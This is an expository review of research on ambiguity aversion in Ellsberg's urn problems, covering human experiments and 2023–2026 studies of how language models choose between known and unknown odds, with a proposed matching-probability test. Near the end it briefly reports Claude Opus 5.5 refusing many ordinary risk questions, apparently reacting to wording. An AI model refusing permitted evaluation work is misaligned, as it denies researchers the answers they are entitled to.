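Aydogan, Berger and Théroude (2023), in *More Ambiguous or More Complex?*, tried to separate complexity from ambiguity by varying the number of balls in the unknown urn. People tended to prefer larger unknown urns to smaller ones. The smooth model, in which the agent averages over the possible mixes, can explain this, because a larger urn puts less probability on extreme mixes if all mixes are equally likely. But the tendency did not hold for an urn with a single ball, which is the most ambiguous by this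 measure, since it must be all red or all black, but also the simplest, with only two possible contents. Aydogan and colleagues conclude that people respond to both complexity and ambiguity.

### Suspicion of whoever filled the urn

In a typical experiment, the experimenter fills the unknown urn, or at least could know what is in it. Chen argues that participants may be applying a sensible everyday rule of avoiding deals with someone who knows more than they do. If so, they object to someone else knowing the odds rather than to their own ignorance.

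To test this, Chen had participants generate the ambiguity themselves. In 16 sessions in Zurich, 418 people each sent one of two symbols, such as a heart or a smiley, to the others in the room. For each person, the symbol that most of the others had sent became the outcome of an "ambiguous coin". Participants then valued bets on either symbol and on heads or tails of a fair coin, with a prize of €4. Bets on the symbols were more popular than bets on the fair coin in 14 of the 16 sessions. Participants in these sessions had no direct incentive to value the bets carefully, so Chen also ran five sessions that rewarded the choice between bets. These used a virtual urn containing one symbol from each of the other participants, and again more people chose the ambiguous bets.

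This result doesn't show that people like ambiguity once suspicion is gone. Participants were far more likely to bet on the symbol they had sent themselves. If they expected others to choose as they had, they would have put their chance of winning above 50%. Chen acknowledges that this belief could have outweighed a small aversion to ambiguity.

Other attempts to remove suspicion have given mixed results. Chen reports that Li, Turmunkh and Wakker also had fellow participants fill the urn and found no aversion. Oechssler and Roomets instead determined the mix by where balls landed after dropping through a board of irregularly placed nails. The volunteers who hammered in the nails didn't know what the board was for. Most participants were still ambiguity averse. Chen objects that the instructions told participants the aim was to make the contents unpredictable, which may have put them off the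 ambiguous bet.

The results of Kocher and colleagues are harder to explain by suspicion. The experimenters didn't know the mix either, each participant picked a winning colour before learning anything about the bets, and anyone could inspect the bag afterwards. Participants still showed aversion when the bets offered even chances of a gain. Binmore and colleagues counted out and shuffled cards in front of participants. They think this openness may partly explain the low aversion they measured, and cite a study by Pulford in which drawing attention to possible deceit increased aversion. Suspicion probably adds to measured aversion but does not account for all of it.

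### A bet that ambiguity can only improve

All these explanations leave open whether people avoid ambiguity because the odds might be bad or because they dislike not knowing them. The two-ball Ellsberg problem separates these motives. Someone draws a ball from an urn of red and blue balls, puts it back and draws again, and the bet wins if the two colours match. If *p* is the share of red balls, the chance of winning is

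*p*² + (1 − *p*)² = 1/2 + 2 × (*p* − 1/2)².

The squared term can't be negative, so the chance is never below 1/2. It is 0.52 for a 60:40 mix and 0.82 for a 90:10 mix. The bettor doesn't know the odds of the unknown urn, but they are at least as good as those of a known 50:50 urn.

Jabarian and Lazarus (2023), in *A Two-Ball Ellsberg Paradox*, offered 708 people in the United States such bets with a $3 prize. They asked each person what guaranteed payment would be as good as each bet, and asked twice to reduce the effect of careless answers.

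| Bet | Chance of winning | Average value |
|---|---|---|
| One draw from the known urn, colour of choice | 50% | $1.18 |
| Two draws from the known urn, colours must match | 50% | $1.10 |
| Two draws from the unknown urn, colours must match | 50% or more | $1.01 |

The paper gives two headline figures. Its abstract reports that 55% of people (54.9%) valued one draw from the known urn above two draws from the unknown one. Its introduction reports that 45% (44.6%) valued two draws from the known urn above two draws from the unknown one. These figures are from the 2023 version. An earlier version, Jabarian and Lazarus (2022), reports only the 55%.

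The 45% figure is the better measure of ambiguity aversion, because both bets in that comparison have the same format. About half of the 17-cent gap between the highest and lowest averages in the table is between the two bets on the known urn, which have identical odds. That half can't be due to ambiguity and may reflect a dislike of complicated bets. The shares also count any positive difference in value, however small, so some of the people they count may simply have answered inconsistently. But the average gap between the two-draw bets is nearly 9 cents, too large to be due to chance.

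Most participants seem to have understood at least part of the problem. A group of 179 valued the two-draw bet at $0.99 when the urn held 40 to 60 red balls out of 100, at $1.32 when it held 60 to 100, and at $2.08 when it held 95 to 100. Counting ties as correct, 147 of them ranked the three bets correctly. Jabarian and Lazarus conclude that people dislike ambiguity for its own sake, not just because it might lead to a worse result.

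That conclusion goes somewhat further than the evidence. The same group valued the wholly unknown urn at $0.97, no more than the urn with 40 to 60 red balls, even though the chance of winning with 40 to 60 red balls is never above 52%. Many may not have realised that an unknown mix could only help them. The experiment also couldn't rule out that people imagined a fresh mix for each draw. Participants gave about the same value to drawing one ball from each of two separate unknown urns. That bet loses for certain if one urn is all red and the other all blue, so someone who confused the two bets would have an ordinary reason to fear bad odds.

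The results also bear on Halevy's explanation. In the 2022 version, the correlation between people's dislike of the unknown two-ball bet and their dislike of a compound lottery was 0.95 after correcting for measurement error, so the two reactions seem to have largely the same causes.

### A considered preference or a misunderstanding?

Kuzmics and colleagues examined the same issue with choices that no standard theory of ambiguity aversion allows. In their 2022 experiment, participants could bet on white from a known urn, with a 49% chance of winning, or on green or yellow from an unknown urn that held only those two colours. Before the bet, the experimenter would draw two balls from the unknown urn, replacing each one. Participants said in advance which colour they would bet on after each possible sample.

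In a mixed sample, green then yellow is exactly as likely as yellow then green, whatever the urn contains. Someone who bets on green after one order and on yellow after the other therefore wins half the time when the sample is mixed. Betting on white after both wins only 49% of the time. Yet 17 of the 27 participants planned to bet on white after both, and 15 of those 17 said they would also have bet on white without any samples. The experiment was small, but standard theories can't explain the choice of white here, and the typical Ellsberg choice may well have had the same cause.

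In Kuzmics and colleagues' coin-flip experiment, some people chose the 49% bet over a coin flip between green and yellow. The experiment also tested whether explanation changes people's minds. One video explained why the coin wins half the time, and another explained that the odds are unknown again once the coin has landed. Some groups chose with the videos and others without, and some groups were not offered the coin-flip bet.

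| Is a coin-flip bet on offer? | Chose white, no videos | Chose white, both videos |
|---|---|---|
| No | 26 of 58 (45%) | 35 of 60 (58%) |
| Yes | 20 of 54 (37%) | 13 of 56 (23%) |

Offering the coin made a large difference to how many people chose white when they had seen the videos, but no significant difference when they hadn't. It should matter a great deal to anyone who is ambiguity averse in the way the theories describe. The results suggest that many people hadn't fully understood the standard description, and that some of them remained ambiguity averse once they did. Kuzmics and colleagues estimate that at least 23% of people make choices inconsistent with every standard theory, up to 35% are ambiguity averse as the theories describe, and the rest fit expected utility.

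These are rough estimates from comparisons between small groups, and the rise from 45% to 58% could be due to chance. Among participants who weren't offered a coin bet, 17% said the videos had made their preferences less clear. But some people appear to hold the preference firmly. Chen cites a 1974 study by Slovic and Tversky in which 80% of participants still made ambiguity-averse choices after reading about the paradox.

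### What to compare a machine with

The share of choices that go to the known urn is a poor human baseline for language models. A model that answered at random would choose the known urn half the time, close to the human average, without having any attitude to ambiguity. A model that always chose it could be strongly averse to ambiguity, or only slightly averse but very consistent.

A better baseline is a set of matching probabilities for unlikely, even and likely events, measured separately for gains and losses. The human evidence suggests some aversion for even and likely gains, and neutrality or ambiguity seeking for unlikely gains and for even or likely losses. Experiments disagree about unlikely losses, so the baseline should allow a wider range there. A model that avoided unknown odds in every case would not choose as people typically do, even if it matched them exactly on Ellsberg's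 two urns.

The comparison should include the spread between individuals as well as the average, since a mildly averse average can come from a roughly even split between people who respond to ambiguity and people who don't. The conditions must also match, including who filled the urn and whether people saw the known and unknown bets together. Repeating each question with the colours swapped would help separate a preference from noise. A few bets like the coin flip, where choosing known odds means accepting a lower chance of winning, would show whether the model has understood the problem. Human choices are a poor standard for those bets, because 23% of people chose the worse option even after watching both videos.

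## What do language models choose in Ellsberg's problems?

At least three studies have tested language models on Ellsberg's problems. Most of the models chose the bet with known odds, usually far more consistently than people do, but GPT-4 switched to the unknown odds when researchers reframed the urn problem as an order for exotic fruit. Chen, Kirshner and colleagues (2023), in *A Manager and an AI Walk into a Bar*, tested two OpenAI models for eighteen biases, including ambiguity aversion. Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Economics of AI*, included a pair of urn bets among sixteen questions for models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Rationality*, tested small models that anyone can download and modify.

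| Study | Models | Choice | Trials | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | GPT-3.5, GPT-4 | three-colour urn and two business versions | 30 per condition | GPT-4 averse in two versions and ambiguity seeking in one; GPT-3.5 mostly unclear |
| Bini and colleagues | GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Llama 3 70B | two urns, bets on both colours | 100 per model | known urn for both colours every time |
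| Tak and colleagues | Qwen3-4B, Qwen3-8B, Llama 3.1, Olmo3-7B | two urns, bets on red only | varied by prize, wording and option order | known urn nearly every time for most models |

The commercial models in these studies came out between 2022 and 2024, several generations before the ones in use at the end of 2026. Tak and colleagues tested some newer models, but those are much smaller than the leading commercial systems.

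### Bets on coloured balls

Bini and colleagues described one urn with 50 red and 50 black balls and another with 100 balls in an unknown mix. The model chose an urn for a bet that paid $20 on red, then chose again for a bet that paid $20 on black. They ran this prompt 100 times on each model at a temperature of 0.5, a setting that allows some randomness in the answers. (The paper's summary table lists this item as question 5 and its appendix lists it as question 6.)

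GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3 70B chose the known urn for both colours in all 400 runs. This was the only one of the six preference questions on which all four models always gave the typical human answer. On a question about loss aversion, for example, GPT-4 and Llama 3 70B never gave it. But only slightly more than half of people choose the known urn, so a model that always chooses it doesn't reproduce the human pattern.

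Two features of the prompt may have made the answers more uniform. Both bets were in the same prompt, so the model may have repeated its first answer for the second bet, even though Bini and colleagues told it to treat the two scenarios separately. They also always listed the known urn first, so a model that always picked the first option would have scored as perfectly ambiguity averse.

The four models don't always pick the first option. When Bini and colleagues listed a gamble first and a sure $500 second in another question with the same format, all four chose the $500 every time. But the order could still matter when a model has no other reason to choose, and the two urns are equally good for anyone who thinks red and black are equally likely.

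Tak and colleagues controlled for the order of the options by randomizing it. In one version of their prompt, the known urn held 25 red and 25 black balls, the unknown urn held 50 red and black balls in an unspecified ratio, and a red ball from either urn paid $30. They varied the prize and the wording between trials. Most models still chose the known urn nearly every time, so order can't explain their choices.

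However, the winning colour was always red, so a model that expected fewer red balls than black ones in the unknown urn would choose the known urn without being ambiguity averse. Bini and colleagues ruled out this explanation by asking about both colours. Each study addresses a weakness in the other, but they used different models.

When Tak and colleagues tested the instruction-following version of Olmo3-7B, it chose largely by the order of the options, which made it appear neutral towards ambiguity. If the known urn comes first half the time, a model that always picks the first option chooses that urn half the time. In the fixed order that Bini and colleagues used, with the known urn first, the same behaviour would have looked like complete ambiguity aversion.

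Chen and colleagues used the three-colour urn instead, and added a sentence stressing that only the total number of black and yellow balls was known. They listed "red" first in its pair and "black or yellow" second in its pair, so a model that always picks the first option can't produce the ambiguity-averse pattern of "red" and then "black or yellow".

Chen and colleagues ran each condition 30 times on the June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, at a temperature of 1. They compared how often the model chose each option in the first pair with how often it chose the corresponding option in the second, without matching the two answers from each run. The table gives the chi-squared statistic for each comparison, which is 0 if the shares stay the same and 60 if all 30 answers move from one option to the other.

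| Wording | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Coloured balls | 0.11 (no clear shift) | 39.5 (averse) |
| New product standard | 4.31 (borderline averse) | 37.3 (averse) |
| Fruit imports | 0.22 (no clear shift) | 32.3 (ambiguity seeking) |

GPT-4 was clearly ambiguity averse with the coloured balls. GPT-3.5 showed no clear shift, but that doesn't show it was neutral towards ambiguity, because it often overlooked that the black and yellow balls had a fixed total and sometimes couldn't determine which bet was better. Chen and colleagues conclude that the more capable model showed the stronger bias once it "understood" the question.

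### The same problem as a business decision

Chen and colleagues also rewrote the three-colour problem as two business decisions with the same probabilities. In one, the manager of an electronics company has to prepare for a new government standard. There is a 1/3 chance that the standard will cover energy efficiency and a 2/3 chance that it will cover either waste management or data security, but nobody knows how that 2/3 divides between them. The company can prepare for only one standard in the first question, and for two in the second.

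GPT-4's answers shifted towards ambiguity aversion. It favoured energy efficiency over waste management more in the first question than in the second, where both options also included data security. Preparing for both waste management and data security has a known 2/3 chance of being right. If GPT-4 had simply thought energy efficiency was more important, it would have favoured it equally in both questions.

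In the other decision, an importer chooses which fruit to order for next season. Exactly one of three fruits will become popular. Mangosteen has a 1/3 chance, and durian and rambutan share the other 2/3 in unknown proportions. The importer first chooses between mangosteen and durian, then between mangosteen with rambutan and durian with rambutan. An ambiguity-averse importer would choose mangosteen and then durian with rambutan, but GPT-4's answers shifted strongly toward the opposite choices.

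A belief that durian would sell better can't explain this shift, because it would favour durian in both questions. GPT-4 may have shifted because it took variety into account. An importer might want two fruits that complement each other, or to combine a fruit whose chance is known with one whose chance isn't. With coloured balls, only the chance of winning matters. If GPT-4 did consider variety, its answers may reveal more about how it thinks an importer should plan than about its attitude to ambiguity.

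GPT-4's answers to the urn problem did not predict its answers to a decision with the same stated odds. This matters for language model agents because their work resembles ordering stock more than betting on balls drawn from an urn.

### Known odds and unknown odds

The results for Qwen3-4B don't fit the explanation that a model chooses the known urn because it is cautious about everything. Tak and colleagues gave the model a choice between a sure amount of $10 to $100 and a gamble with stated odds. The gamble's average payoff ranged from 15% below the sure amount to 15% above it. When Qwen3-4B could reason before answering, it switched sharply from the sure amount to the gamble at about the point where the gamble's average payoff became higher. It also showed little loss aversion when it could win or lose money on a coin flip.

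When it knew the odds, Qwen3-4B behaved almost exactly like an agent that maximises its average payoff, but it strongly preferred the known urn when the other urn's odds were unknown. These results are compatible, because always choosing the known urn doesn't lower the average payoff if red and black are equally likely. None of the three studies measured a matching probability, so they don't show how much chance of winning any model would give up to avoid ambiguity.

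GPT-4's attitudes to risk and ambiguity also differed, but in the other direction. It was risk averse in one inventory problem and ambiguity seeking in another. In the risk problem, Chen and colleagues offered a choice between two orders. One earned $5,500 or $4,500 with equal probability, and the other earned $9,500 or $1,000 with equal probability. GPT-4 preferred the first, even though its average profit was $250 lower. However, the two inventory problems differed in more than whether the odds were known.

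Tak and colleagues tested whether models' choices followed four axioms of expected utility, such as transitivity, which requires anyone who prefers A to B and B to C to prefer A to C. Models that reasoned before answering broke these axioms less often. This doesn't show that reasoning removes ambiguity aversion, because the axioms concern options with known odds. They don't include Savage's sure-thing principle, which Ellsberg's three-colour choices violate, so a model could score perfectly and still be ambiguity averse.

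### Telling a model to be a rational investor

Bini and colleagues tried to make their models' answers more rational by telling them, in one sentence at the start of each prompt, to think of themselves as rational investors who use the expected utility framework. Across the twelve models and six preference questions in the study, this raised the share of rational answers by 4.3 percentage points. Telling the models instead to act as real-world retail investors lowered it by 3.9 points.

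These averages don't show how much of the improvement came from the urn bets, which could account for all of it or none. An average rise of 4.3 points across six questions could come from a rise of about 26 points on one question and no change on the others.

Even a model that followed the instruction perfectly could keep choosing the known urn, since its average winnings would be the same with either urn. A proper test would make avoiding ambiguity reduce the model's average winnings, for example by offering a 45% chance of winning on the known urn and letting the model pick its own colour for the unknown one.

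With the instruction, the models were also 11.4 percentage points more likely to classify their reasoning as analytical rather than intuitive, and 6.6 points more likely to report confidence above 0.9. Answers that the models classified as analytical were more often rational, and Bini and colleagues conclude that the instruction works partly by shifting the models toward analytical reasoning. However, the models had to state their choice before giving their explanation and type of reasoning. Since a language model writes its answer in order, these labels may describe the choice after the fact rather than the process that produced it.

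Longer instructions did not help when Bini and colleagues tried them on three questions about gains, losses and small probabilities, rather than ambiguity. A four-step procedure for calculating expected utility did not work significantly better than the single sentence. A summary of research on human biases, with a warning to avoid those mistakes, produced a share of rational answers about 29 percentage points lower than the single sentence did. An instruction meant to reduce ambiguity aversion could also backfire, so developers would need to test it on ambiguous choices before relying on it.

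### Inducing sadness

Tak and colleagues also tried to change the models' choices by inducing sadness. They cite research in which sadness made people less ambiguity averse, and they wanted to see whether the same would happen with language models. They induced it in two ways:

- **By prompt.** They told the model to act as a person feeling sad and gave it examples of what such a person might say.
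- **By changing internal activations.** Activations are the numbers a model computes as it processes text. Using a set of texts labelled by emotion, Tak and colleagues found a direction in these numbers that separates sad text from neutral text. They then pushed the activations in that direction while the model worked on the question.

In the second method, the activation *h* at a chosen layer becomes

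*h* + β × *v* / ‖*v*‖,

where *v* is the direction for sadness, ‖*v*‖ is its length and β sets the strength of the push. For Qwen3-4B, they changed two of the model's later layers and used a β of 35 for their main results.

The sad prompt made Qwen3-4B modestly more ambiguity averse, while changing its activations made it less so, especially when the prize was large. Only the second effect matches the research on people. Changing the activations also reduced ambiguity aversion in the reasoning version of Olmo3-7B, but Qwen3-8B behaved erratically.

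Tak and colleagues suggest that a prompt makes the model reason about how an emotional person would choose, whereas changing the activations gives the reasoning itself an emotional tone. In their example, which uses fear instead of sadness, Qwen3-8B had to choose between $100 today and $105 tomorrow. It said it was indifferent when the prompt didn't mention fear, but when it did, the model reasoned that a frightened person would want security and took the $100. If Qwen3-4B similarly assumed that sad people play it safe, this would explain why the sad prompt made it choose the known urn more often.

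The drop in ambiguity aversion could simply reflect more random answers. Qwen3-4B started close to the maximum, so more randomness would bring its share of known-urn choices down towards 50%. Tak and colleagues found that both methods made the models somewhat less consistent with the axioms of expected utility, and that stronger interventions did more damage. But randomness alone wouldn't obviously explain why the effect was larger for large prizes. Pushing the activations by the same amount in a direction unrelated to emotion would help separate the effect of sadness from that of disruption.

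### What might newer models choose?

The three studies give some reason to expect ambiguity aversion in newer models. GPT-4 showed it more clearly than GPT-3.5, and Tak and colleagues found it in models that reason before answering. Bini and colleagues found that, across the six questions about preferences, their four main models gave the typical human answer 27 percentage points more often than those models' four predecessors. Larger models gave rational answers to these questions about 33 percentage points less often than smaller models of the same generation.

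These comparisons, like those for the rational-investor instruction, combine ambiguity with other preferences. Bini and colleagues chart the urn results for the eight smaller or older models but give figures only for all six preference questions combined. For example, Claude 3 Haiku gave the typical human answer most of the time on three of the six questions, and Claude 2 did so on only one.

Bini and colleagues suspect, but did not test, that the trend comes partly from training on human feedback, in which people's judgements of a model's answers shape its later behaviour. If they are right, the trend might not continue in models whose developers rely more on other training, such as rewarding correct solutions to mathematical problems.

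Several studies from 2026 test newer models on related questions. In *Free Energy Heuristics*, Bogdan (2026) tested seven models, including two frontier systems, on questions where nobody can assign reliable probabilities, such as forecasts of one-off events and decisions that depend on what an opponent will do. Bogdan varied how much the models reasoned before answering and collected 7,875 responses. On these questions, longer reasoning lowered accuracy by an estimated 17.3 percentage points (95% credible interval 7.7 to 25.5). Matched questions with definite answers showed no such drop.

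The effect was clearest in the capable mid-sized and larger open models. It was weaker in the two frontier systems, and the two weakest models showed no effect or the opposite effect. The study measured answer quality rather than a preference for known odds, so it doesn't show whether these models are ambiguity averse. But it gives a reason to vary the amount of reasoning in future urn tests, since a model might choose differently after long deliberation than when it answers immediately.

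Two other papers test language models against theories of rational choice. *Probing Outcome-Level Resemblance and Mechanism-Level Alignment in LLM Risk Decisions* (2026) discusses Ellsberg's paradox but uses the St. Petersburg game, in which a player flips a coin until it lands heads and the prize doubles with each flip. The average payoff is infinite, yet people will pay only a modest amount to play. Because the odds are known, the game tests attitudes to risk rather than ambiguity. *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* (2026) applies a method based on subjective expected utility, the theory Ellsberg challenged, to language models' decisions, so it is closer to his concerns.

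## Do those answers reveal a real and stable attitude?

Language models mostly chose the urn with known odds in Ellsberg's problems, but an agent can make that choice without disliking unknown odds. The choices would be better evidence of an attitude if they stayed the same when the bet changed but the ambiguity remained, and if they predicted what the model does in other settings. Recent studies have tested whether models' attitudes to risk are stable in this way, which gives some indirect evidence about ambiguity.

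### Other reasons to choose the known urn

A model that bets only on red may choose the known urn because it expects fewer red balls in the other one, so a test must also ask about black. Even a model that chooses the known urn for both colours may only be breaking a tie, because the two urns are equally good if it thinks red and black are equally likely. An experiment on risk shows how such a tie can mislead. Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking AI Risk Behaviors*, offered models either a gamble that paid 20 tokens or nothing with equal probability, or a sure amount that varied from 5 to 15 in whole tokens. The full-size GPT-5.6 switched from the gamble to the sure amount at 9.49 tokens. They count this as perfect risk neutrality, even though the gamble pays 10 tokens on average and so ties with a sure 10.

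The model probably took the gamble over a sure 9 tokens but took a sure 10 over the gamble, which would put its switching point about halfway between. A researcher who offered only the sure 10 would have seen the model take it every time, and might have called the model strongly risk averse. Its choices fit a rule of picking the option with the higher average payoff and taking the sure amount in a tie. The most common score on small lotteries in *Human-Like Generalization of Risk Preferences in LLMs* (Fish, Sosa and Murthy, 2026) fits the same rule. A model could treat Ellsberg's urns this way too, choosing the known urn every time when it holds 50 winning balls and never when it holds 49.

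Ellsberg's problem is also famous. Many textbooks and articles describe the urns and say which one most people choose, and language models train on text like this. A model might repeat the typical answer, or recognise the puzzle and give the answer it associates with a rational agent. Neither would reveal much about how it handles an unfamiliar choice. Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026) faced the same difficulty with classic gambles in *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, so they wrote similar ones with different details to make memorised answers less useful. Changing the numbers in Ellsberg's problem may not be enough, because a model could still recognise it from the coloured balls in unknown proportions.

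The order of the options can also determine the answer. Ge and colleagues tested 20 models on pairs of gambles, varying the order and whether the gambles were presented as gains or losses. Models trained for mathematical reasoning hardly changed their choices, but conversational models often did, and they were more sensitive to both changes than the 360 people who answered the same questions. Olmo3-7B's apparent neutrality showed that randomising the order isn't enough, so researchers also need to report the results for each order separately.

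### Measuring the price of known odds

A better test would measure matching probabilities. For an urn of red and black balls in unknown proportions, it could work as follows:

1. **Find the match for red.** Offer a bet on red from the unknown urn against a known chance of the same prize, and vary the known chance. Ask each question many times, with each option first in half of the runs. Suppose the model takes the known chance in 6 of 20 runs when it is 40%, and in 16 of 20 when it is 45%. Drawing a straight line between these points puts the even split at 40 + 5 × (10 − 6) / (16 − 6) = 42%.
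2. **Find the match for black.** Do this in separate conversations, so that the model can't copy its earlier answers or hedge one bet with another.
3. **Find the match for "red or black".** This bet always wins, so its match should be 100%. A model that would rather have a known 95% chance has misunderstood the question.
4. **Subtract the two single-colour matches from the match for both colours together.** If red and black each have a match of 0.42, they sum to 0.84, and the shortfall is 1 − 0.84 = 0.16.

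The shortfall measures ambiguity aversion because the model's beliefs about the colours cancel out. Let *q* be the chance the model gives to red, and suppose it marks down every ambiguous bet by the same amount, *a*. Its match for red is *q* − *a* and its match for black is (1 − *q*) − *a*, so the sum is 1 − 2*a*, whatever *q* is. A shortfall of 0.16 means *a* is 0.08. The model would give up to eight percentage points of winning chance to have known odds, or an average of $8 per bet with a $100 prize.

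| Match for red | Match for black | Sum | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | no aversion |
| 0.42 | 0.58 | 1.00 | no aversion, but expects fewer red balls |
| 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.84 | averse |
| 0.34 | 0.50 | 0.84 | equally averse, and expects fewer red balls |
| 0.55 | 0.55 | 1.10 | ambiguity seeking |

All but the last of these models could choose the known urn every time in a single question about red at even odds.

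Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Prospect Theory for LLMs*, used a similar procedure to find out what models take words like "likely" and "doubtful" to mean. They had models choose between an option with a stated chance of winning and one with an unknown chance described by one of 14 such expressions. They varied the stated chance and interpolated to find where the model would choose each option half the time. The method therefore works on language models, but a low match for "likely" could reflect what the model takes the word to mean rather than a dislike of vagueness. An urn avoids this problem because the red and black balls must add up to 100.

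The test should also include likely and unlikely events, since a single pair of even chances can hide important differences. Take two models that both have a match of 0.45 for red and 0.45 for black. One marks down every ambiguous bet by 0.05. The other follows the formula that reproduced the usual human pattern, 0.1 + 0.7 × *p*, where *p* is the evenhanded estimate. This raises chances below one third and lowers those above it. With ten equally likely colours, the models respond very differently to bets on just one or two of them:

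| Bet | Evenhanded estimate | Match if marked down by 0.05 | Match under the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| One colour | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.17 |
| Two colours | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.24 |
| The other nine colours | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.73 |

For both models, the match for one colour and the match for the other nine sum to 0.90, a shortfall of 0.10. But one model avoids unlikely ambiguous prizes and the other seeks them out. Comparing the matches for two single colours with the match for the pair also distinguishes the models. For the model that avoids these prizes, the single-colour matches sum to 0.10, less than its match of 0.15 for the pair. For the model that seeks them out, they sum to 0.34, more than its match of 0.24 for the pair.

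For losses, the match is the known chance of losing that the model treats as equivalent to the ambiguous one. Ambiguity aversion makes the matches for red and black add up to more than 1. If a model treats an unknown chance of losing on red as equivalent to a known 58% chance, and does the same for black, the sum is 1.16.

Finally, the test should use settings that don't look like Ellsberg's. For example, a customer who speaks only Portuguese calls, and the model can send the call to either of two teams, where a random member will answer. In one team, 42 of the 100 members speak Portuguese. In the other, every member speaks either Portuguese or Spanish, but not both, and nobody has recorded how many speak each. Other runs would use a customer who speaks only Spanish. The model may well expect one language to be more common, but that belief cancels out in the sum. GPT-4 may have valued variety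 when it was ordering fruit, but the model has no reason to do so here, because all that matters is whether the call reaches someone who can help.

### Helzner's thirty urn gambles

One study used a much wider range of urns but, as its author explains, does not test ambiguity aversion. In *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization*, published in July 2026, Jeff Helzner gave GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet choices from a pool of 30 urn gambles that paid between $0 and $3. Helzner (2026), in *From Insurance to Urns*, describes three tiers of ambiguity:

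| Ambiguity | Gambles | Example |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8 | 100 balls: 40 red, 30 blue, 20 green and 10 white |
| Moderate | 12 | 90 balls: 30 red and 60 black or yellow, with at least 15 of each |
| High | 10 | 90 balls: 30 red and 60 black or yellow in an unknown mix |

The model first wrote a short assessment of each gamble, then chose among two to four of them on the basis of those assessments. Helzner used about 100 choice problems, each in three orders, at five temperature settings. This gave about 1,500 choices per model. The analysis assumes that the chance of choosing option *i* is

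*e*^(*s* × *V*ᵢ) / Σ *e*^(*s* × *V*ⱼ), with the sum running over every option *j* on offer.

*V* is an option's expected utility and *s* is the model's sensitivity to it. At *s* = 0 the model chooses at random, and when *s* is large, it almost always picks the option with the highest expected utility. GPT-4o's estimated sensitivity fell from 110 at a temperature of 0 to 52 at a temperature of 1.5. Claude's showed no clear trend, but the estimates were too imprecise to rule out a decline as steep as GPT-4o's.

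Neither result is evidence for or against ambiguity aversion. The analysis estimates the model's beliefs from its choices, so it can interpret aversion as pessimism about the odds. Suppose a gamble in the high tier pays $3 on black, and an ambiguity-averse model treats it as if only 20 of the 60 uncertain balls were black. The analysis could record this as a belief that black is rare and still give the model a high sensitivity. If no set of beliefs can reproduce the choices, the analysis attributes the mismatch to randomness and lowers the sensitivity. Helzner concludes that the analysis cannot distinguish an attitude to ambiguity from distorted beliefs or noise.

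The main analysis also pools all three tiers. Helzner suggests estimating sensitivity separately for each tier in future work. Separate estimates would not be enough to identify aversion, because a language model might also choose less consistently among ambiguous gambles if they were harder to assess. As Helzner notes, testing for aversion requires a model of choice with a separate parameter for ambiguity attitude, such as alpha-maxmin.

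### How stable are attitudes to risk?

Mikaelson and colleagues found that most newer models give more consistent answers about risk than older ones, and are closer to risk neutral. In the token gamble, the switching point for full-size GPT models rose from 7.57 tokens in GPT-4.1 to 9.29 in GPT-5.1 and 9.49 in GPT-5.6. Mikaelson and colleagues suggest that models became more stable because they increasingly choose whichever option has the higher average payoff, a calculation that gives the same answer however the question is worded.

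The models' explanations of their choices support this. Older models usually calculated the average payoff too, but more often chose against it because of details in the scenario. Among choices that followed the average payoff, the share of explanations that ignored the scenario rose from 35% for GPT-4o to 93% for GPT-5.6. These explanations may not describe how the models actually decided, as the paper acknowledges.

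Claude Opus 5 was an exception, as the least stable of the four models. Mikaelson and colleagues measured stability by the standard deviation of the switching point across repeated runs, so a lower score means a more stable model. Opus 5 scored 0.312, compared with 0.034 for Grok 4.6, 0.030 for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.002 for Gemini 3.8 Flash. Mikaelson and colleagues misread these figures in one sentence, where they call Opus 5 "substantially more stable than the other models". Changing the order of the options moved Opus 5's switching point by 0.95 tokens, and showing all the choices together instead of separately moved it by 1.46.

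Opus 5 was also strongly risk averse in six of thirteen realistic scenarios. In one, it could either make a fixed share of decisions without human review or gamble for a much larger share. In the answer Mikaelson and colleagues quote, it took the fixed share and explained that it didn't think it should be trying to maximise its independence. This may not be risk aversion, since a model that doesn't want more independence has no reason to gamble for it.

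Claude Opus 5.5 refused so many questions that Mikaelson and colleagues left it out of their main analysis. They describe the model as more extremely risk averse, but refusing to answer is not the same as choosing the safe option. In the scenario about independent decisions, it refused 89% of the time when the gamble came first and 1% when the sure option came first, which suggests it was reacting to the wording.

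Models that answer one question consistently can still become more risk averse as the stakes rise. GPT-5.6 Sol was risk neutral for a gamble worth $10 on average, but would give up about 8% of the average payoff to avoid the risk in one worth $10 million. Claude Sonnet 5 would give up 10% at the lower stakes and 24% at the higher. A matching probability measured with a $20 prize may therefore not apply to a decision with much more at stake.

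Ge and colleagues also varied how models learned the odds, giving them either stated probabilities or a history of 20 or 100 past payoffs. Histories moved every frontier model they tested away from maximising its average payoff, conversational models much more than reasoning models. A history puts a model closer to the position of an agent that learns from results, because 15 wins in 20 tries leaves some doubt about the true chance. But both gambles in a pair came with histories, so the models had no option with known odds to prefer. The gap could come from difficulty summarising a list of payoffs as well as from any reaction to ambiguity.

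### Do answers about bets predict anything else?

Fish and colleagues tested whether answers to hypothetical questions carry over to realistic ones. They surveyed 54 models about risky activities such as skydiving, had them choose between lotteries and sure payments, and asked them for advice on dilemmas that people had written about their own lives. They kept the 29 models that were capable and consistent enough for their scores to be meaningful. Survey scores predicted how risky a model's advice was, but lottery choices did not. A model that scored one point higher on a seven-point survey recommended the riskier option about five percentage points more often.

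Many models treated small lotteries as maths problems and gave nearly identical answers, so those answers could hardly predict how the models would differ elsewhere. The models' choices did differ when Fish and colleagues used prizes of $1,000 or more, but these choices also failed to predict advice. Claude Opus 5, for example, was fairly willing to go whitewater rafting in the survey, but preferred a sure $30,000 to a 1% chance of $10 million, which is worth $100,000 on average. Ellsberg's urns resemble the lotteries much more than the surveys. This is a reason to doubt that urn choices predict what a model does elsewhere, though Fish and colleagues did not test ambiguity.

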